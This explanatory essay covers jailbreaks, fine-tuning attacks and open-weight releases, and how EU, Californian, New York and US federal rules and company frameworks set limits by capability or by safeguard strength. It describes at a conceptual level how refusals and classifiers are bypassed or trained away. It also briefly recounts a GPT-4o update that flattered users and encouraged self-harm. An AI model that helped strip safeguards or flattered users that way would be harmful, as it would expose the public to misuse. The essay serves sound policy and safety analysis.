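# Jailbreaks, Fine-Tuning Attacks and Open Weights: What They Mean for AI Regulation

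## Jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks and open weights

Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks are ways to get a language model to do things its developer has tried to prevent. A jailbreak works through the prompt, the text a user sends, and leaves the model unchanged. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further so that it stops refusing or regains an ability the developer had suppressed. Both become harder to contain once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download a private copy and alter it.

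Safeguards, meaning any measures that aim to stop misuse, can fail, so regulators have a choice. They could limit a model's release according to what it can do with its safeguards removed, or they could let a developer make a dangerous ability publicly available as long as the safeguards around it withstand a stated level of attack. Which approach makes more sense depends largely on where the safeguards are located and what the developer can still do once someone gets past them.

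### Where the safeguards sit

A large model has billions of numbers called weights, which a comparatively short program uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Training sets their values. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and gains most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or programming. Post-training adjusts the same weights to make the model more useful and have it refuse certain requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish two ways of producing a refusal. The developer can train it into the weights, for instance by having people rate the model's answers and adjusting the weights towards answers that score well. If the model runs on company servers, a separate AI system called a classifier can also detect the dangerous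 request and trigger a refusal.

Refusal training does little to erase the knowledge a model gained in pre-training. A model that declines to explain how to make a toxin may well still contain the explanation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes knowledge as hard to remove from a model once it is there. Attackers exploit this by getting models to produce content they normally would not.

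*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguards, including classifiers and the controls around them, for a hypothetical developer. An input classifier checks every request, rejects harmful ones and logs the incident. If a harmful request gets through, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and can still block the reply. Users pass an identity check when they open an account. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in egregious cases a report to the police. The developer pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it updates the model and the classifiers with newly found ones. Clymer and colleagues chose safeguards they expected leading companies to use, though a real company's safeguards may differ.

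Two releases in June 2026 showed that a model is separate from its outer safeguards. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one new model. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported that Fable 5, the public version, hands certain requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. This is called vetted access, where the developer opens the less restricted version to users only after checking who they are and what they want the model for.

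### Prompting, retraining and editing

Refusal training works from examples, and no set of examples covers every way to phrase a request. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of messages, that gets past both the training and the classifiers. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of prohibited tasks. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same response as unrestricted access would, and that runs automatically or is trivial for a person to follow. Once someone has found one, using it on each further question takes almost no effort, and they can share it with others.

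Fine-tuning is ordinary practice. A hospital may train an existing model on medical notes, or a developer may adapt one to a language the original company neglected. An attacker uses the same process with different training examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when no one intends it to, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) classes as an accident risk. Attackers don't need to download a model, because several companies sell fine-tuning as a service on their own servers. Casper and colleagues note that some of the research on these attacks used such services.

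Someone who has the weights can also edit them by changing some of the numbers directly, cutting parts out, or merging the model with another one. Casper and colleagues use "tampering" to cover both fine-tuning and editing. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard when the attacker has the model's weights. Tse and colleagues count it among the central unsolved technical problems for open-weight models.

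### Levels of access

How much of this an attacker can try depends on how the developer offers the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with seven levels. Five positions on these scales matter for misuse.

| Level of access | What an attacker can change | What the developer can still do after release |
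|---|---|---|
| Chat, through an app or website | The prompt | Monitor conversations, patch the model or its classifiers, ban accounts, withdraw the model |
| Programming interface, through which other software sends requests | The prompt, the number of requests, and the software around the model | Monitor requests, patch, cap the volume, ban customers and withdraw the model, though with a poorer view of the final users |
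| Hosted fine-tuning | The prompt and the training examples, and through them the weights of a copy on the company's servers | Screen the examples, test the altered copy, keep classifiers around it, ban the customer, delete the copy |
| Weights held by vetted parties | Everything, if a holder turns malicious or a copy leaks | Choose the holders, bind them by contract, stop further downloads; monitor and patch only with the holders' cooperation |
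| Open weights | Everything, including whether any outer safeguard runs at all | Publish a corrected version, ask hosting sites to take copies down |

The biggest change in oversight comes when a model's weights leave the developer's servers. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can alter a model considerably, but every query to the altered model still passes through the company's servers, where a classifier can check it. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without anyone else seeing their queries.

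Developers can try to keep some of that control by giving the weights only to vetted parties, but this depends on those parties' good faith and security. Tse and colleagues recommend such controlled downloads as one of several steps short of full publication. Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered a programming interface, and it published the full weights last. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, and the account relies on the company's own announcement, so the case is better evidence that a staged release is feasible than that it caught any problems.

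Weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues point out that stolen weights would carry the risks of open ones, possibly with none of the mitigations, since a thief has no reputation or licence to protect. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case.

A developer can offer the same model at several levels of access at once. Axios reports in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the start-up Thinking Machines released the full weights of its model Inkling for download while also offering the model on its own fine-tuning service. Controls on such a service may deter a careless customer, but a determined attacker can download the weights instead, so the worst-case risk depends on the least restricted form of access.

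Researchers are looking for options between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A developer could keep part of the model on a server, tie the model to particular hardware, or release it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues treat these as experimental. Existing encryption schemes, for example, are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

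### Why publication is irreversible

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights that had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have released a better version, but it could not have made anyone switch to it or reliably stopped people from using existing copies.

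Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from the large hosting sites as a significant barrier for casual malicious users, and the UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, adds that halting downloads slows the spread. Neither measure deletes copies that people have already downloaded. Thinking Machines, which favours publication and calls safe open-weight models public goods, also acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that release is irreversible. Because release can be postponed but not undone, a developer in doubt has a reason to wait. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from the same irreversibility that misuse of these models is a shared concern of all countries, wherever the release takes place.

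Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to actors with resources comparable to the developer's. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters most. A skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, and people who could never have done the work can then download it. The developer can't reverse this, though it can patch a universal jailbreak for a hosted model, which spreads in the same way.

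Hosted safeguards such as classifiers, account systems, logs and ban lists are separate from the model's weights, so they aren't included when the weights are released. Some developers publish a classifier alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. A bundled classifier offers no protection against a capable attacker, but the UK AI Security Institute still sees value in providing one because it guards against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and gives honest developers something to build into their products.

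Two kinds of protection stay with a model when its weights are downloaded. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and can keep hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns the material. An unaltered copy of a model with refusal training still refuses, so Justin Cappos, a cyber security professor whom CBS News interviewed for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, overstated the case when he described the safeguards on an open-weight model as "gone". How long the refusals last once somebody tries to remove them is an empirical question.

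Open source requires more than open weights, although people often use the terms interchangeably. An open-source model comes with its essential components, such as weights, source code, training data and documentation, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Bengio and colleagues note continuing disagreement about which components the definition requires. By most definitions, Meta's Llama models are not open source, because Meta attached restrictive licence conditions and released the code for running them but not the code for training them. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model, and a licence that forbids harmful use restrains only people who choose to comply with it.

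### Two measurements that often get confused

A statement that a model "is dangerous" or "is safe" can rest on either of two quite different tests.

One test measures what a model can do without its safeguards. Evaluators use a version that answers every request, which Bowen and colleagues call the pre-mitigation model. Companies often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so the developer may have to build this version specially for the test. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues also want an estimate of how capable a well-resourced actor could make the model by fine-tuning it for harmful work. This may exceed what the released model can do even when it refuses nothing.

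The other test, described by Clymer and colleagues, measures the capability an attacker reaches after a given effort against working safeguards. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get them answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer of the model without safeguards). For each tester, evaluators plot a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent evading safeguards. Testers keep their accounts throughout, because constant bans would make the results erratic. Whenever the system would have banned a tester, the evaluators add time to that tester's record, using a separate estimate of how long an attacker needs to get past the identity checks again. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. The grading scale requires a version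 of the model without safeguards, so a developer must prepare for the other test to do this one properly.

Suppose a model with its safeguards removed could guide a beginner through most of a dangerous procedure, but testers facing the full safeguards need 200 hours to get one useful answer. A critic who cites the capability and a developer who cites the 200 hours are both right about the hosted product. If the developer publishes the weights, the 200-hour figure no longer applies, because the testers spent that time getting past classifiers and bans that the downloaded model doesn't have.

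Bowen and colleagues make much the same distinction, based on whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how well it refuses harmful requests. They think a model without dangerous capabilities may be fit for release even if it refuses poorly, though the poor refusals are a warning about its successors. If a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses consistently, they think a hosted service may be acceptable with restrictions, but they oppose publishing the weights and want highly reliable safeguards before the company offers even hosted fine-tuning. If a model has dangerous capabilities and refuses poorly, they would allow no deployment until the safeguards improve.

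Both tests are more likely to understate danger than to overstate it. Better prompting or new tools may bring out abilities that the evaluators of the stripped model missed, and a red team that finds no way past the safeguards has not shown that none exists. The effort test has a further weakness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes arguing that a system lacks the capability to cause harm from arguing that red-teaming has shown how robust the mitigations are. It acknowledges that red-teaming can measure how hard the dangerous capability is to reach, but that translating this measurement into an overall level of risk still needs research.

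### Uplift and marginal risk

A model's capabilities do not necessarily add risk, since a person may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the other means available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information allow.

A model's uplift can differ from its marginal risk. Suppose 3 in 10 beginners can fix a dripping tap with a manual and a search engine, and 6 in 10 can with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is the additional 3 in 10. If another company then releases an equally helpful chatbot, its uplift over the manual and search engine is the same, but it adds nothing because everyone who wanted that help already had it. If the task were building a weapon, the second chatbot would have high uplift and a marginal risk near zero.

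These terms are often used more loosely than the definitions suggest. In the model that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer first estimates the risk without its assistant. It then estimates the risk with the assistant deployed, based on how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time and how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards increase the time a novice needs to succeed, and the developer uses the red team's curves to estimate this effect. Clymer and colleagues call the difference between the two risk estimates uplift. Because the first estimate assumes that every other model already on the market is still available, their figure is close to what others call marginal risk. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a claim about uplift or marginal risk.

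The baseline also rises with each improved release. If the newer chatbot had helped 7 in 10 beginners complete the repair, its release would have increased the success rate by only 1 in 10, but three more releases with the same improvement would enable every beginner to succeed. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a difficulty for any policy that judges releases one at a time, because each release can look acceptable compared with the one before it while the total effect keeps growing.

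## What current laws and company policies use as a trigger

Most laws on advanced AI models apply to developers based on numbers that are fairly easy to check, such as the computing power used in training or the company's annual revenue. What a model can do without its safeguards, and how well those safeguards hold, usually matters only later, when a covered developer has to choose what to test and how to respond to the results. A small model can therefore fall outside a law even if it is dangerous and easy to jailbreak. The leading companies' own policies use a model's capabilities as the trigger instead, but the companies can change those policies.

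### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The legal test is capability, and computing power is a proxy for it. One practical advantage of this proxy is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists.

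Computing power is a rough guide to capability, because better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less of it. A provider can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the 10²⁵ figure as under review. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, also allows thresholds to reflect how a provider will place the model on the market. This would give the Commission some basis for setting a lower threshold for open weights, though Article 51 does not set one.

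Openness does matter for the lighter duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Most must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and supply information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts open-source providers from the last two duties if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. A licence with restrictions like those Meta put on Llama would not obviously qualify.

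The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the provider publishes the weights. Another recital says early notice to the Commission is especially important for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

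The Act doesn't specify how strong a safeguard has to be. The detail is in the Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's duties. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the rule that a provider who follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, declined to sign the code.

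The Code's chapter on safety and security uses both of the measurements that the previous section distinguished. Signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, and release it only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Their mitigations must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and must account for how they release the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also commits them to keep assessing whether the mitigations work. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* lists suggested measures, including training the model to refuse harmful requests and opening access in phases, starting with registered API users.

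Of the legal texts covered here, this comes closest to a safeguard rule, which permits a dangerous capability if its safeguards withstand a stated level of attack. But the Code doesn't state a level, such as how many hours of red-teaming the safeguards must withstand or how much fine-tuning refusals must survive. For open weights, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release and emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. A signatory whose open model has a dangerous capability, and whose mitigations would not survive fine-tuning, would have trouble showing that the remaining risk is acceptable, though how much trouble depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "robust enough".

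Someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals usually takes on none of these duties. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* quotes a definition of a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a person who modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is over 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a fine-tuning attack needs a tiny fraction of that. The rule exempts a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes, but it also leaves the original developer as the only party with a duty to plan for tampering. A developer can't avoid the duties by shrinking its own model. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the computing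 power behind the larger original still counts when a developer compresses its weights or distils it into a smaller model by training the small one on the large one's output.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it, though withdrawing an open model stops only new downloads. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

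### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies based on computing power and revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The heaviest duties fall on frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, what mitigations they apply and how they protect unreleased weights. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

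SB 53 doesn't specify where a company must set its capability thresholds or how robust its safeguards must be, but it allows the state to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A company's voluntary commitments can therefore become enforceable in California, which gives it a reason to word them carefully or vaguely.

The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts. A person who fine-tunes someone else's model with a modest amount of computing power is not a frontier developer. Developers must report incidents such as harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries that follow from stolen or tampered weights, and a loss of control that injures someone. A jailbreak is not a reportable incident in itself,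 so a developer who learned that a universal jailbreak was circulating could have no duty to report it if no such harm had followed.

SB 53 also includes some marginal-risk reasoning. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained model that can be adapted to many tasks). Because rival models' answers don't count towards this baseline of available information, the baseline doesn't rise each time a competitor releases a slightly more helpful model.

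New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law, with the same two thresholds for large developers. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies on disclosure instead.

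An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went much further on altered copies. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It also defined "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and copies combined with other software. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives caused or materially enabled critical harm, and could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more, at a cost above $10 million, would have become responsible for the result.

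For open weights, this would have been close to a capability rule, because a developer who expected strangers to strip out the refusals could hardly have claimed that relying on them was reasonable care. The bill's drafters did accept a practical limit on the duty to be able to shut a model down, which covered only copies under the developer's control. Newsom objected on different grounds, arguing that a threshold based on size and cost could give a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept a computing threshold but dropped the liability for derivatives.

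### The United States federal government

The federal approach uses only a model's cyber capabilities as a trigger, not computing power or revenue. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get it early. The order says that none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

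CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days. It also quotes David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, as saying that participants in his discussions agreed the order was meant only for models with a meaningful step-change in cyber capability.

The White House finalised the testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government tests models without their safeguards, as customers would get them, or both. The order's wording suggests that models are selected by capability, since it doesn't mention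 safeguard strength as a reason to include or exclude a model.

The order doesn't mention open weights either, but the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, attribute this to three people familiar with the policy. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reports that officials told companies of the decision at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. The decision is well reported, but both accounts rely on unnamed sources and the exact wording of the exemption is unknown.

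A capability threshold already leaves out open models that are too weak to reach it, so the exclusion matters only for those strong enough to qualify. Testing before release would be most useful for these models, since release is irreversible. It is hard to say whether any existed in August. Dahlkamp and colleagues write that open models did not yet match the top American systems, while Bloomberg describes a wave of Chinese open systems that rivalled them. There is still a practical case for the exclusion, because the scheme is voluntary and Chinese developers had little reason to hand unreleased models to the US government. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

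Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it a de facto licensing regime, citing steps that include a Commerce Department export-control action on 12 June.

The administration has since added commitments that depend mainly on which companies signed. On 29 September six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers: controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, outside auditors, and a board committee that reviews the audits. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Baker Botts' list has no separate terms for open weights. Reuters' *US administration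 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that at a December meeting the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and aimed for a first board review by 31 January 2027.

A safeguard failure may become a federal trigger in its own right. In October President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its reported charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have to tell the government about attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would go further than California's law, which applies only after harm occurs. Reports differ on how far the idea has progressed. A Reuters story, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), reported that the task force said on 9 October that developers must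 report security incidents. About a week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* described mandatory reporting as still under consideration.

Congress had several binding proposals before it by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A finding about risk could then trigger the bill's strongest power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate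 negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

Two other proposals in Crowell & Moring's survey address safeguards directly. Senator Mark Warner's would ban software designed to bypass AI safety controls, placing a duty on attackers' suppliers rather than on developers. Senator Maria Cantwell's would require developers to promptly report failures of critical safeguards. A separate proposal for a mandatory "kill switch" would have to account for copies outside the developer's control, as SB 1047's drafters did.

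The Senate draft would also override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but under an outline Trahan released on 19 November, more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. Democrats won both chambers in November while the White House stayed Republican, so it is unclear which version will pass, if any.

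### Company frameworks

The large American developers each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model reaches them. Reaching one of these capabilities triggers the response, which is mostly safeguards. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is an example.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model is "High" in a field if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In cyber security, Critical includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, because the model could do damage before release if someone stole it or it acted on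 its own.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). That step depended on capability alone, since no outside user could yet have jailbroken the model. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level.

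Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra. The rating had not changed, so the decision rested on safeguards and on who would get access. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A strict capability rule would have blocked the public release at that rating, whereas OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards. OpenAI could not have relied on the same measures if it had published the weights.

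Under the same framework, an open release can still depend on the model's capability. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI itself fine-tuned the model for harmful biological and cyber work. It released the original model after concluding that even the fine-tuned version did not reach the framework's High capability level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties stronger protection to capability. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The release of Claude Fable 5 followed much the same pattern as Astra's. Anthropic imposed the restrictions because of the underlying model's cyber capability, and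 its confidence in its safeguards allowed it to release a public version.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* describes the basis for that confidence. Anthropic said internal and external red teams had found no universal jailbreak, though it didn't specify whether they had found narrower ones. It kept all user traffic for 30 days to support its safeguards, and it tuned the classifiers so cautiously that they sometimes blocked harmless requests. The article also gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over Fable 5's sensitive requests. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of a set of known software flaws from a high-level description, and safeguards cut that to 1%. Regulators would use the 80% figure under a capability rule and the 1% figure under a safeguard rule. The 1% comes from Anthropic's own test, and CyberScoop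 doesn't report how it would change under sustained attack.

The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for misuse. When a model reaches one, Google reviews a safety case before releasing the model outside the company. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable with the mitigations in place.

Meta wrote its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 with open releases in mind. Under the framework, Meta would withhold a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic outcome until mitigations had lowered the risk. It would stop development if the model could "uniquely enable" such an outcome and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of marginal risk, because a model does not uniquely enable something that other tools already make possible.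 Because the test also depends on the form of deployment, the same capability could be acceptable on Meta's servers but unacceptable as a download. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta then released its most advanced models with open weights without publishing an assessment against the framework, which did not commit it to publish one.

They also point out that, as a result, one developer can judge a model too dangerous to publish openly while another publishes a comparable one after minimal evaluation. Competition can also loosen the stricter policies. Anthropic's new condition is one example. Another is OpenAI's framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

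### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers it | Main duty | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market; about 10²³ operations as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Exempt from documentation if genuinely open source |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | High impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure it | No exemption |
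| EU Code of Practice | Signing it, as a provider of a systemic-risk model | Capability tiers; mitigations robust to jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks | Covered; robustness must fit the form of release |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Covered, no exemption |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same two thresholds | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Covered, no exemption |
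| California, SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million training cost | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Covered, including most altered copies |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | None; voluntary access for up to 30 days | Reportedly left out of testing |
| White House accord | Signing it | Internal controls, audits and board review, without formal enforcement | No separate terms in the four layers |
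| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before deployment; at Critical, during development too | gpt-oss-120b tested after harmful fine-tuning |
| Anthropic | Capability | Stronger safeguards; restricted access for Mythos 5 | Main Claude models are hosted only |
| Google | Critical capability levels | Safety case before outside release | Depends on the mitigations available |
| Meta (2025 framework) | Significant uplift, or uniquely enabling a catastrophe | Withhold the model until risk falls, or stop development | Judged by the planned form of deployment |

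## The case for setting limits by capability

Under most of the company policies described above, a company can release a model with a dangerous capability once it has added stronger safeguards. Supporters of a capability rule think these policies rely too much on safeguards, especially when the developer plans to publish the weights. They want regulators to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and so to measure what the model can do without them and base the limit on the result. Most want this rule only for open weights and accept looser limits for models that stay on a company's servers.

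### The argument step by step

1. Safeguards fail in ways that nobody can reliably predict.
2. A developer can't recall published weights.
3. Once the weights are public, somebody with enough skill will remove the safeguards and share the altered copy.
4. Above some level of biological or cyber capability, misuse could cause more harm than society can absorb.
5. A developer should therefore not publish a model that reaches this level without its safeguards, however reliably the original refuses.

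The difficulty of predicting how long safeguards will last matters as much as the fact that they fail. If developers could show that refusals would survive a year of attempts to remove them, a regulator could base a rule on that figure. Tse and colleagues doubt that anyone can show this yet. A small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and an attacker can get the safety-trained model to write them. Reviewers have also used test methods that made defences look more durable than they were.

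*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that every decision before publication matters more because publication can't be undone. Tse and colleagues add that a developer who publishes the weights can't choose which kinds of attacker get access, which is one reason they want evaluators to test for the worst case. Testing the model as released is a poor substitute, and it gets worse as models grow, because the gap between what they do with and without their safeguards widens.

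OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, described earlier, are one such measurement. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), harmful fine-tuning improved the model's performance, especially in biology, but it still performed worse on average than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. A capability rule would need a result like this for every model that might be near the limit.

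No test can settle how much harm is too much. Tse and colleagues treat the threshold as a balance between the danger a release creates and society's capacity to withstand it. If every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders, for instance, a model that explained how to use such DNA would be less dangerous than it is now. The same model could therefore be above the threshold one year and below it another.

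### What the limit would cover

Company policies already contain wording that a regulator could borrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cyber equivalent is the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Anthropic used such thresholds to decide when to strengthen its safeguards. Under a capability rule, a developer would not be allowed to publish the weights of a model that reached one.

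Tse and colleagues propose three zones instead of a single threshold. In the green zone, even maliciously altered copies pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

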